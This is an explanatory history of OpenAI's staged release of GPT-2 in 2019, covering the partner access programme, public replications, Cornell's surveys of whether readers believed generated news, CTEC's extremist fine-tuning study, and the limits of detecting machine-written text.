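# GPT-2's staged release and early access for misuse researchers, 2019

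## February to August 2019: why OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and who got early access

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word after another. OpenAI, a research lab in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions because it feared people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, spam and abuse. The lab released the other three over the following nine months, smallest first, and studied the effects between releases, an approach it called staged release. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes had early access to the larger versions so they could study them.

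### What OpenAI had built

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word of a text from all the words before it. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the training data was 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To keep out junk, the lab used only pages that had been linked on the discussion site Reddit and had earned at least three points there from other users. To generate text, a user types an opening. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software adds one of the likelier words to the text and repeats the process.

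OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample from GPT-2. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training pages, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Even so, it could stay on topic for a page or more, and OpenAI considered the quality unprecedented.

The four versions of GPT-2 have 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters, the values a model learns during training. Versions with more parameters usually produced more coherent text. Many texts from 2019 list the two smallest as 117M and 345M because OpenAI's first counts were wrong, as it later noted alongside the code.

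A lab releases or withholds a model's weights, the file of its trained parameters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer, or fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of texts so that it writes in the style of those texts. OpenAI had done this with Amazon reviews and got a model that wrote reviews for a given star rating and product category. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot get the copies back. According to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, one member of OpenAI's policy team reasoned that a lab that uploads its weights gives up its only chance to shape how people use the model. A licence gives the lab only weak control. OpenAI's licence for the small model asked users to behave responsibly and to label the output, but Shevlane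 knew of no attempt to enforce it.

### The February decision

OpenAI named four misuses it could foresee: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating the production of abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. It said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and described the smaller release as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It also admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

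The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press, not from that announcement. A day later, Cockburn (2019) attributed the judgement to OpenAI in the Independent article *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, and other outlets used similar words. The headline had some basis, since OpenAI had held a model back for fear of misuse, but it made a trial that the lab expected to revisit sound like a final decision.

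OpenAI had several motives for withholding GPT-2. Staff had played with the model throughout its development in 2018, and a senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that some colleagues had urged the lab not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. By the turn of the year, the same person was generating fake stories about Theresa May and Brexit on a laptop in an airport, and was startled by how good they had become. The decision was also partly symbolic, because staff expected much stronger models within a few years and wanted the field to have practised holding something back by then. They were also in a hurry because Google researchers had, in January 2019, listed the generation of long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related system, and OpenAI wanted to shape the discussion first.

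Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy work, gave a further reason, quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI's 'deepfakes for text', GPT2, may be too dangerous to be released*. Clark said that the lab could not foresee everything a model might do without testing it, and that many people outside the lab were better at thinking up malicious uses. This is an argument for involving outsiders, but OpenAI had no programme for doing so in February.

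### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI introduced the programme in May, when it updated its announcement to describe two mechanisms, staged release and sharing larger models with partners.

| Date | Model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124M | A technical paper and code for sampling text; no training data and no larger weights |
| May 2019 | 355M | A dataset of outputs from all four sizes, a portion of the training text, and a first analysis of how to detect the outputs |
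| 20 August 2019 | 774M | The legal agreement for sharing models, and a technical report on the experience so far |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5B | The final version of that report |

The output dataset let researchers anywhere study text from the 1.5B model six months before they could run the model themselves. It held roughly 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings.

For the May release, OpenAI listed the factors it had considered: how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human help that required, how soon others would publish something similar, signs of misuse in the wild, and demand from legitimate users. It judged the 355M model riskier than the 124M model but far less risky than the 1.5B model, and thought many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355M. OpenAI said it was still uncertain about some of these factors.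 It gave no thresholds for them, so outsiders could not have used the list to predict when the next model would be released.

### The partners and their terms

In August OpenAI named its four partners and described their research. Cornell University was studying how susceptible people are to disinformation generated by language models. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, was exploring how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2 online. The University of Oregon was developing "bias probes", tests for prejudice in the model. The University of Texas at Austin was studying whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned on specialised material, and whether a detector built for one language model would work on another. All four partners were studying both the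 774M model and the unreleased 1.5B model. OpenAI planned to release the 1.5B model within months but said that a partner's findings could change the plan.

OpenAI either supplied the model itself under a non-commercial agreement or gave the partner a secure interface for sampling text from it, and some partners could have both. Researchers can read the model's output through an interface, but they need the weights to fine-tune the model or change how the software picks each word, as a determined propagandist would. A team could hardly have answered the Texas question through an interface alone.

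Researchers at the University of Washington who asked for access told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered them only a demonstration version of a smaller model, with no weights and no control over the sampling method. They had wanted to try a sampling method whose output is harder to detect. They gave up on the offer and built their own model, Grover.

In broad terms, the agreement allowed a partner to use the model only for purposes OpenAI had approved and barred the partner from sharing it. The partner had to update OpenAI on the research every four weeks and send it a copy of any manuscript 30 days before submission. OpenAI could then block publication, but only on safety grounds. The partner bore more of the liability than OpenAI did. The agreement also included terms for termination, after which the partner could no longer use the model.

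These terms may have limited the independence of the findings. OpenAI's approval of uses was the least visible constraint and possibly the strongest, because it could stop research before it began, leaving no suppressed paper behind. The monthly updates let OpenAI see results about its own product early. The veto was narrowly worded, but the partners were there to study misuse, and someone could call a vivid demonstration of misuse unsafe to publish. Unequal liability and the risk of losing the model halfway through a project would make most university lawyers cautious, whatever the researchers thought.

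OpenAI staff and researchers from Cornell and CTEC co-wrote the report that accompanied the November release, and Miles Brundage of OpenAI co-wrote Cornell's later journal paper. Those findings are therefore joint work between a developer and outside specialists, not an external audit.

There is still a fair case for the arrangement. Nobody can study an unreleased model without the developer's consent, and a developer that withholds weights for fear of misuse can hardly share them without conditions. The veto did not let OpenAI block a paper for being embarrassing or bad for business. OpenAI also published the agreement for others to reuse, so critics could read the terms. Not all the results were convenient for OpenAI, which wrote that Cornell's early finding that readers believed GPT-2's news stories nearly as often as real ones made it more cautious about releasing language models. The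 restraints were also temporary, since from November 2019 anyone could download the 1.5B model and repeat the partners' experiments.

The decision to have only four partner teams is harder to defend. Each team studied a different question, so nobody was checking another team's answer while OpenAI was still deciding what to release. In April 2019, a member of OpenAI's policy team alarmed a senior colleague by pointing out how far they were from having enough research to make good decisions.

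### Objections to withholding

Many AI researchers disliked the policy from the start, and some of their complaints were about status as much as safety. Journalists had tried GPT-2 before other scientists could, and researchers outside the four partner teams had to wait for each larger model along with the general public. Critics also objected, with reason, that scientists learn what a model can do by having many people probe it, and that the policy prevented this. Vanya Cohen, then a recent master's graduate of Brown University, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding large language models slowed countermeasures, because the models were the best tools for spotting text they had written.

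OpenAI responded partly with the output dataset and partly with its choice of partners. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a great deal with detection but had no idea how someone might use a model to bring down a government in East Africa, whereas disinformation specialists did. That seems right, and it explains why OpenAI brought in political scientists and terrorism researchers, but it does not explain why the team at Washington could not have the weights.

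A second complaint was that withholding the model was a publicity stunt. OpenAI was moving away from its non-profit form in 2019 and raising capital, and critics thought a frightening model made good advertising. Others saw nothing special in GPT-2, which was a larger version of a familiar design, and one researcher joked on Twitter that a slightly better score on a standard test had apparently made it dangerous. Shevlane points out that a lab can hardly avoid this charge when it calls its model new and risky, because it is also claiming scientific credit. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark replied that the field had no precedents for handling high-stakes research and would one day need them, so OpenAI was setting one.

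One day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai set out a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), though he did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published both a plea for release, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and a defence of the lab, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. The defence argued that fake media was easier to make than ever, at a time when people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

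Events could test only one of the objections, that others would rebuild the model. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two. OpenAI had conceded in February that some groups had the skill. It claimed only that withholding the model would at first reduce the number of groups likely to rebuild it, and would allow time for discussion.

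### The replications

The first public challenge came from Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany. In June 2019 Leahy announced a copy of the 1.5B model and a plan to release it on 1 July, and invited objections. The project had taken about 200 hours. Google had provided the computing power free through a programme for researchers, and Leahy estimated its value at around $43,000.

Clark and two of GPT-2's creators, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, talked with Leahy for an hour. They described the possible dangers in more detail than the announcement had, but Leahy was still inclined to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, persuaded Leahy not to. Shlegeris thought that releasing this particular model would do little harm, but that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that it should be normal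 by then for researchers to delay a release without ridicule or penalty. Six days after the first post, Leahy published a second, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, and kept the model private.

The episode is weaker evidence than it seems that staged release could hold. Leahy's copy performed worse than even the 124M model that OpenAI had already published, so withholding it deprived potential misusers of nothing, and Leahy later agreed that the decision was symbolic. Still, it shows that someone with no tie to OpenAI would change course for the sake of a norm. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs also held back their larger models to match OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought the fears were overdone.

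On 20 August, OpenAI said that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, although it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown, put their own 1.5B model online for anyone to download. They had adapted Grover's published code and rebuilt the training data from Reddit links. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the model scored close to the original on most tests. They stressed that two master's students with no background in language modelling had built it, and argued that a great many others could do the same, so defenders might as well have the model too.

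They valued the computing for one such training run at about $50,000, and Google again supplied it free. The whole project took ten training runs and about ten times as much computing, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. The two had at first wanted only to study GPT-2 but did not get access from OpenAI, so its narrow access programme helped cause the release it was meant to prevent. They wrote to GPT-2's creators several times with technical questions and got no reply, though they never told the policy team that they meant to publish.

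Shevlane estimates that OpenAI delayed malicious users' access to a downloadable model comparable to the 1.5B version by four to seven months, and calls this a partial success. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy but might be valuable as a precedent. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20.

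## July 2019 to 2020: Cornell's tests of whether readers believed GPT-2

OpenAI's fear of machine-written fake news rested on the assumption that readers would believe it. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, and Miles McCain, founder of the organisation Politiwatch, tested that assumption in three survey experiments between July and October 2019. They published results as they went, so sources give several different percentages. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) later brought the three experiments together.

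### A seized ship and hand-picked stories

Kreps and McCain imagined a propagandist who writes the opening of a false story and has GPT-2 write the rest. To imitate this, they took a May 2019 New York Times article about North Korea's protest against the American seizure of one of its cargo ships, gave GPT-2 the first one or two paragraphs, and had it finish the story.

Kreps and McCain began with the 355M model, which anyone could download. They explained in a Foreign Affairs article, available in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*, that they generated 20 continuations of a real article's opening and kept the three most convincing. They then recruited about 500 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and split them into four groups. One group read the real article, and each of the others read the real opening followed by one of the three continuations.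 Everyone rated the story as very, somewhat, not very or not at all credible. Kreps and McCain later surveyed about 500 more people for each of the 774M and 1.5B models.

The selection mattered a great deal, because some of the raw output was gibberish. One discarded story went from Kim Jong Un to an Easter menu with chocolate chip pancakes. According to the paper's *Appendix* (2020), the researchers also filtered out stories with obvious factual errors, such as one in which Congressman Ted Lieu chaired a committee that does not exist and one that explained DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim's father. Yet both passages appear in the texts that respondents read, so the filter was looser than the *Appendix* suggests. Most readers believed the stories anyway.

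| Share who found the story credible | What they had read |
|---|---|
| 83% | The real Times article, in the first survey |
| 72% | The most believed of the three 355M stories |
| 58% | The least believed of the three 355M stories |
| About 66% | The hand-picked 355M stories together |
| About 75% | The hand-picked 774M and 1.5B stories |

In August, OpenAI compared the best of three stories (72%) with the original (83%), though it noted that the 72% came from one cohort. This finding made OpenAI more cautious, but it concerned a model the company had already released in May. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the report that accompanied the full release, gives the figure of 66%. That is probably the average of the three stories, which would be right if the middle one scored about 68%.

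Solaiman and colleagues described the 774M and 1.5B stories as statistically similar to real Times articles, with scores of around 75%. That claim is weak because, with about 100 readers per story, two equally believable stories could easily score ten points apart by chance. One 774M story scored higher than the real article and every 1.5B story, probably more because of the small samples and the hand-picking than because of the models themselves.

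The appendix gives conflicting dates for these surveys. Its text has 24 July for the 355M model, 10 August for the 1.5B and 9 September for the 774M, while its table has 1 July, 24 July and 10 August respectively. The table is more plausible, since 9 September is also the date of a different experiment. Either way, the surveys were weeks apart, so differences between the models' results could partly reflect changes in the news or in who signed up.

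Two features of the study's design probably made GPT-2 seem more convincing than it was. First, every synthetic story opened with real Times text about a real event, so readers had good reason to trust the opening. A propagandist's opening would be false, and nobody tested whether GPT-2 could make a false one believable. Second, the questionnaire measured belief in the story and never asked who or what had written it, yet Kreps and colleagues concluded that people are largely incapable of telling AI text from human text.

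About a quarter of those who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and a similar proportion said the same of the 355M story that readers believed least. If a propagandist wants reach more than trust, this may be more worrying than the results on belief.

### The October follow-up

In October, Kreps and McCain tested stories that nobody had hand-picked. Hand-picking shows a model at its best, but a campaign that posts thousands of stories cannot have an editor review each one. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of the same Times article. A short program deleted advertisements, newsletter notices and unfinished final sentences, but discarded no stories. About 200 respondents per model then each read a different story.

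This time the researchers measured credibility with three questions, asking respondents to rate how believable, accurate and clear the story was on a scale from 1 to 4. They added the three ratings and subtracted 2 to get a credibility index from 1 to 10. A score of 6.91 thus means a total of 8.91, or an average rating of 2.97, just below "somewhat" believable, accurate and clear.

| Model | Mean credibility index | Average answer, 1 to 4 |
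|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774M | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 2.97 |

Each step up in model size roughly doubled the number of parameters. The first raised the index by 0.65 points and the second by only 0.19, an increase that was not statistically significant. Of the 200 readers of the largest model's text, 19 gave perfect marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774M model.

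OpenAI wrote that the small gain in credibility from the 774M model to the 1.5B made it more inclined to release the larger model. Kreps and McCain similarly concluded that the 1.5B model did not have a significantly higher capability for misuse than the 774M.

The data are too thin to show that readers found the two largest models equally believable. A non-significant difference means only that the survey could not rule out chance. A test in the appendix compares the full spread of scores for these models and gives a p-value of 0.956, so two identical models would usually produce samples that differed at least this much. The test therefore gives no sign of a difference, but it does not prove equality. The appendix's reliability statistics imply that readers' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. With 200 readers per model, the true effect of moving from 774M to 1.5B could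 be anything from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of nearly 0.6, which would almost match the gain from the first increase in model size.

The survey also does not establish that the gains were shrinking. The gains from the two increases in model size differ by 0.46 points, with a margin of error of about 0.66. The gap in perfect scores, five people in 200, could easily be due to chance. Kreps and McCain expected the difference between the two largest models to become significant with more respondents.

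A lesser worry is that the researchers tested the models one after another instead of randomly assigning people to them. In October, though, the surveys were only a day apart and the groups looked similar. College graduates made up 58% of the 355M group and 64% of the 1.5B group. Graduates tended to be more sceptical in the partisanship experiment, so any bias probably made the largest model seem slightly less believable.

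The use of a single news story is a bigger problem. All 900 texts continued one sentence about one ship, and a larger model might have had a greater advantage on a harder subject or in a longer text. Average credibility is also an incomplete measure of risk. Someone who generates 50 stories and posts the best one cares about the most credible outputs, which is where Solaiman and colleagues thought the 1.5B model had its advantage.

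### How readers explained errors away

Kreps and McCain also asked people what they considered when judging whether the story was credible. Some readers noticed problems in the text. One pointed out that a 355M story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Others complained of contradictions or missing sources, and many could not follow a logical thread. But another reader of a 355M story thought it "very well researched", and a reader of a 1.5B story reasoned that "all bets are off with Trump as president".

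Many readers who spotted an inaccuracy still rated the story credible because the events seemed plausible. This helps explain why different models' scores were so close. Larger models improved more on accuracy than on believability or clarity, but believability mattered more to readers than accuracy did. Several respondents suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author.

The respondents were more educated, more Democratic and more often female than the American public. Kreps and McCain thought this might have made them better at spotting errors, so that the results understated how believable the public would find the stories. That is a reasonable guess, but people paid by the task may also read faster and less carefully than people who chose to open an article.

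### Partisanship, warnings and political views

In September 2019 Kreps and McCain had tried a more divisive subject, the caravans of Central American migrants heading for the United States border. They took one article each from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the centrist Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News, and had the still unreleased 1.5B model continue each article from its first sentence. Two people ranked 20 outputs by quality, and the researchers used the best. Even so, the last paragraph of the Associated Press continuation turned abruptly from the migrants to a meeting held by the Ukrainian president.

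Each of 1,506 respondents read one of nine texts. Each text was an original article, its synthetic version, or the synthetic version under a warning that the article might contain false or misleading information, doctored images and AI-generated content.

Although the texts carried no outlet names, Kreps and colleagues found that Democrats rated the original Huffington Post article most credible and Republicans the Fox one. The warning made Republicans trust the synthetic Huffington Post story less. It also lowered Democrats' trust in the Huffington Post story, but not their trust in the Fox one, which was already low. Because the warning mentioned so many kinds of deception at once, the experiment cannot show what a plain AI label would have done.

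None of the texts measurably changed what people thought about immigration levels. Support for a border wall followed party lines regardless of what people had read. Kreps and colleagues concluded that readers can find a text credible without being persuaded by it.

The distinction is sound, but the experiment was a weak test of persuasion. Everyone read something about the caravans, and the researchers did not ask for readers' views on immigration beforehand. If all nine texts had shifted those views in the same direction, comparing the groups would not have shown it. GPT-2 was also only continuing news reports, with no instruction to argue for anything, and one short article is unlikely to change opinions on a subject people have argued about for years. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain added that people who spread disinformation may not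 be trying to change minds. They wrote that Russia's Internet Research Agency had tried in 2016 to entrench existing divisions, and that a flood of junk might make people stop listening.

### What experiments since then have found

Later work has confirmed that readers rarely treat AI-written news differently from human-written news when nobody tells them the source. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) showed headlines about the war in Ukraine to 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Respondents judged 47% of the AI-written headlines to be mostly or completely real, against 44% of the human-written ones. They were better at telling true headlines from false ones, accepting 57% of the real headlines and 34% of the fake ones. This result is stronger than Cornell's because it separates whether a story is true from whether a person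 wrote it, which the ship experiment did not. Training in journalism may not help much. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news* (2026), journalism students in China and Vietnam rated AI-written news higher on four measures of quality and about the same on the other three.

AI labels have turned out to help only modestly. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested them on an article about universal basic income and found that they lowered its perceived accuracy but had few wider effects. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* (2026), a review of 47 studies, found that labels mostly either had no effect on credibility or had one that depended on the topic and the label's wording.

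Later studies have found stronger evidence of persuasion than Cornell's did. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 people and found that AI-written messages shifted attitudes, even on polarised subjects such as an assault weapons ban. The results most likely differ because these messages were arguments, whereas GPT-2's text only imitated news. Current chatbots can also reply to readers. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The conversations corrected misconceptions, and warning people that the model was biased against their party reduced the effect by only 28%.

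*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) gives a much better answer to the question of size, having tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. Persuasiveness rose with size but with sharply diminishing returns, and the larger models' advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic. This supports Kreps and McCain's hunch about diminishing returns, but not necessarily their reading of the 1.5B model. GPT-2 still had trouble staying coherent in October 2019, so a larger version had room to improve in the respect that mattered.

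A model's size is also a poor guide to its risk once people adapt it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes evidence that further training can make a small open model as persuasive as a far larger one. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive of the leading models and xAI's Grok the least. Prompting the models to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT much less persuasive.

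A real campaign has since used the division of labour that Kreps and McCain imagined in 2019. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, in *Generative propaganda* (2025). Its operators planted invented stories about Ukrainian corruption among ordinary news copied from other outlets. In September 2023 they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite the ordinary news with a political slant. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, though other changes at the site may have contributed. A survey found the new articles as persuasive as the old. After the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site that December, near-identical sites appeared under the names of other American cities.

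## Autumn 2019: CTEC's study of extremist text and the limits of detection

CTEC studied whether extremists could use GPT-2 to write propaganda and whether anyone could detect the output, while Cornell tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie published CTEC's findings in October 2019 in *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda*, which Solaiman and colleagues reprinted as an appendix. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 produced text that kept to an ideology's vocabulary and themes, and an existing detector missed most of it.

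### Four models for four ideologies

CTEC was thinking more about commentary than fake news. Extremists who want to take over the comments under a popular video need a lot of text that is roughly on topic and supports their views. The team thought extremists could use such text to introduce newcomers to an ideology, or to signal to existing members in the middle of an ordinary conversation.

CTEC fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 for each of four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism. It then generated about 50 texts from each copy. Since nobody has a reliable way to score a text's ideology, CTEC used two substitute measures.

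One measure was distinctive vocabulary, scored with a standard formula called tf-idf. The formula multiplies a word's frequency in one set of texts by a factor that shrinks as the word appears in more of the other sets. This factor is usually the logarithm of the total number of sets divided by the number that contain the word. With five sets, a word that appears in all of them scores zero, since log(5/5) is zero, however common it is. A word that appears in only one set has its frequency multiplied by log 5, about 1.6. The ten highest-scoring words for each fine-tuned model fitted its ideology, while those for ordinary GPT-2 came from many subjects.

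The other substitute was topic clustering. The software finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts, without knowing which model wrote each text, and then sorts the texts by those groups. If each model's texts end up together, the models are writing about recognisably different things. CTEC reported clear clusters along ideological lines, though the word lists it printed are less distinct. One list is plainly Marxist and another plainly jihadist, but a third is mostly everyday words such as "say" and "make", and the last mixes "european" and "nation" with "anarchist".

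Both methods count words without assessing what a text argues, so an attack on an ideology can score much like a defence of it. This happened in CTEC's sample, where one text from the white supremacist model argued the other side for several lines before switching back, apparently because the training material had presented opposing views to rebut them.

CTEC also did not test the texts on readers, so the study could not show whether they would recruit anyone. It planned to survey extremism experts and other people to see whether they could tell real extremist texts from synthetic ones, and to have a team of linguists look for signs that a text was synthetic. The survey would have measured only whether the texts passed as genuine. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that CTEC had confirmed that fine-tuning tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human, but CTEC's report contains no reader data to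 support this. CTEC's findings are more relevant to flooding a comment section, where volume may matter more than persuasion.

CTEC did not say which size of GPT-2 it used, and its later publications do not settle the question. By October anyone could download the 774M model, so only a study of the 1.5B model would have needed early access. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) wrote in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that the team had deliberately used a modest rented computer, to match what a group without state backing could afford, and that training took 10 to 12 hours. This hints that CTEC used one of the smaller models but does not prove it. If it did, the partnership gave CTEC a link to OpenAI and a place in OpenAI's report, but anyone could have run the experiment.

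### Whether a few flags can expose a network

CTEC also tried its texts on Grover, the University of Washington's model, which can write news articles and detect synthetic ones. This tested zero-shot detection, in which the detector has had no training on the model that wrote the text. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, had reported in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) that Grover caught 96% of GPT-2's news articles zero-shot. In CTEC's small sample, Grover caught only a small percentage of the texts from the fine-tuned models, but labelled nearly all the human-written texts correctly.

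Fine-tuning may not explain the whole drop. Grover was trained on news, and CTEC's texts were political tracts, so the unfamiliar genre could also have contributed. Grover's near-perfect record on human writing is also less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that labels almost everything human will rarely misclassify human text.

CTEC nevertheless saw a use for such a detector. An analyst who suspects a network of accounts does not need to detect every synthetic post. If the detector almost never flags human writing, flags on even 1% or 2% of the network's posts are grounds for suspicion. Suppose a network publishes 1,000 posts, and the detector flags 2% of synthetic texts and 0.1% of human ones. The analyst should see about 20 flags if a model wrote all the posts, and about one if people did.

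The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the 0.1% false positive rate, and a small sample cannot establish a rate that low. If a detector makes no mistakes on a sample of human texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of texts, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 human texts with no errors. With 200 texts and no errors, the rate could be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 15 false flags in the example against 20 true ones. With 50 texts, it could be about 6%, and a network of real people might then collect more flags than a network of machines.

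On a real network, a model might write only a tenth of the 1,000 posts. The expected number of flags would then fall from 20 to about three, which is hard to distinguish from one. People in extremist groups also repeat each other, so a single human slogan that the detector mistakes for machine-written text could produce 20 flags. An analyst would need to know how often the detector flags real posts from similar groups, which CTEC's test did not establish.

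### What OpenAI's detectors could do

OpenAI began with a simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. On a test set of half human and half synthetic text, where guessing would score 50%, its accuracy was 88% for the 124M model and 74% for the 1.5B model, evidently because larger models used words more as people do.

The results also depended on how the software chose each word. The figures above are for text in which it could pick any word, according to the model's probabilities. When it chose only among the 40 most likely words, a common way to keep text coherent, the same classifier scored 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. Restricting the choice improves the prose but removes the unlikely words that people sometimes use, and a detector can use their absence to identify generated text.

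OpenAI's best detector used RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than generate it. After further training on GPT-2's output, it identified text from the 1.5B model with about 95% accuracy. But it could fail badly on text produced with a different word-choice setting from its training text. A version trained on text in which each word was chosen from the 40 most likely options scored about 99% on similar text, but about 50%, no better than chance, on text produced without that limit.

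Training detectors on text generated by nucleus sampling largely fixed this, as they then did well on text generated by other sampling methods too. Nucleus sampling chooses each word from the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90%, so the number of candidates varies. Detectors trained on a large model's text also worked on text from smaller models, but those trained on a small model's text were less reliable on text from larger ones. Samples from the unreleased 1.5B model were therefore useful for building defences, and OpenAI had published some in May.

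Short texts were harder to detect, and accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 English words, which is longer than many social media posts. Fine-tuning made detection harder for OpenAI, as it did for CTEC. When OpenAI used the original GPT-2 as a zero-shot detector, its accuracy was 83% to 85% on text limited to the 40 likeliest words at each step, but only 76% when the text came from a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Fine-tuning on reviews is a mild change, and someone trying to evade detection could alter the model further.

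In November, OpenAI said that 95% accuracy was not enough for a detector to work alone. Most posts on a real platform are written by people, so even a low error rate produces many false flags. Suppose 1% of a million posts are synthetic, and the detector gets 5% of each kind wrong. It correctly flags 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts, but it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts are human. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, the detector in this example would wrongly flag 990 human posts.

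| Accuracy on both kinds of post | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

A platform could instead set the detector to flag only the most obvious cases, which would miss more synthetic posts but accuse fewer people. CTEC's network argument relies on this tradeoff. Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to depend heavily on information other than the text, such as how quickly an account posts, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. Those signals work just as well against people paid to write propaganda by hand.

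### Whether releasing a generator helps defenders

Grover's creators thought the difficulty of detection was a reason to release models. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported that the largest version of Grover identified its own articles with 92% accuracy after training on 5,000 of them, compared with 73% for the best rival detectors. That result supports Vanya Cohen's complaint that withholding a model holds back countermeasures.

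Their explanation is that nucleus sampling excludes unlikely words, which human writers sometimes use. If the cut-off is 96%, a human writer picks an allowed word about 96% of the time, so the chance of doing so for 100 words in a row is 0.96 to the power of 100, or about 2%. Synthetic text contains only allowed words. To detect this difference, a detector must identify the words the generator would have excluded, and using a copy of the generator is the most accurate way to do that.

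Much of the gap between 92% and 73% came from size, however, because the winning detector had 1.5 billion parameters and its rivals had at most 355 million. Grover, itself a generator, was still the better detector at smaller sizes, but by less. Its 355M version scored 79.5% on the same articles, compared with 70.1% for GPT-2 of that size and 68% for BERT, a text-analysing model that preceded RoBERTa. Among the smallest versions, Grover led by only about four points.

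Zellers argued more broadly in The Gradient that Grover and GPT-2 were not yet good or controllable enough to do serious damage without a lot of human labour. In Zellers's view, withholding them would not stop a well-funded adversary, who could afford to train a bigger model than the largest Grover, which cost only $35,000. Researchers needed the weights, because a restricted interface would either fail to prevent misuse or get in the way of studying defences. The team published the smaller versions of Grover and gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied, compared with OpenAI's four partners. Zellers admitted that checking each applicant took a lot of time and that the team had made up the rules itself.

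Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no defence is impenetrable. They added that RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of similar size did, so the best detector need not be a generator.

The amount of training data may reconcile the two results. Zellers and colleagues gave their detectors only 5,000 synthetic articles, whereas OpenAI could produce as many training samples as it wanted. Building a detector from the generator itself probably helps most when examples are scarce. In another Grover experiment, a detector trained on at most a few hundred articles from the largest model did no better than chance, but adding thousands from a smaller version raised its accuracy to about 78%.

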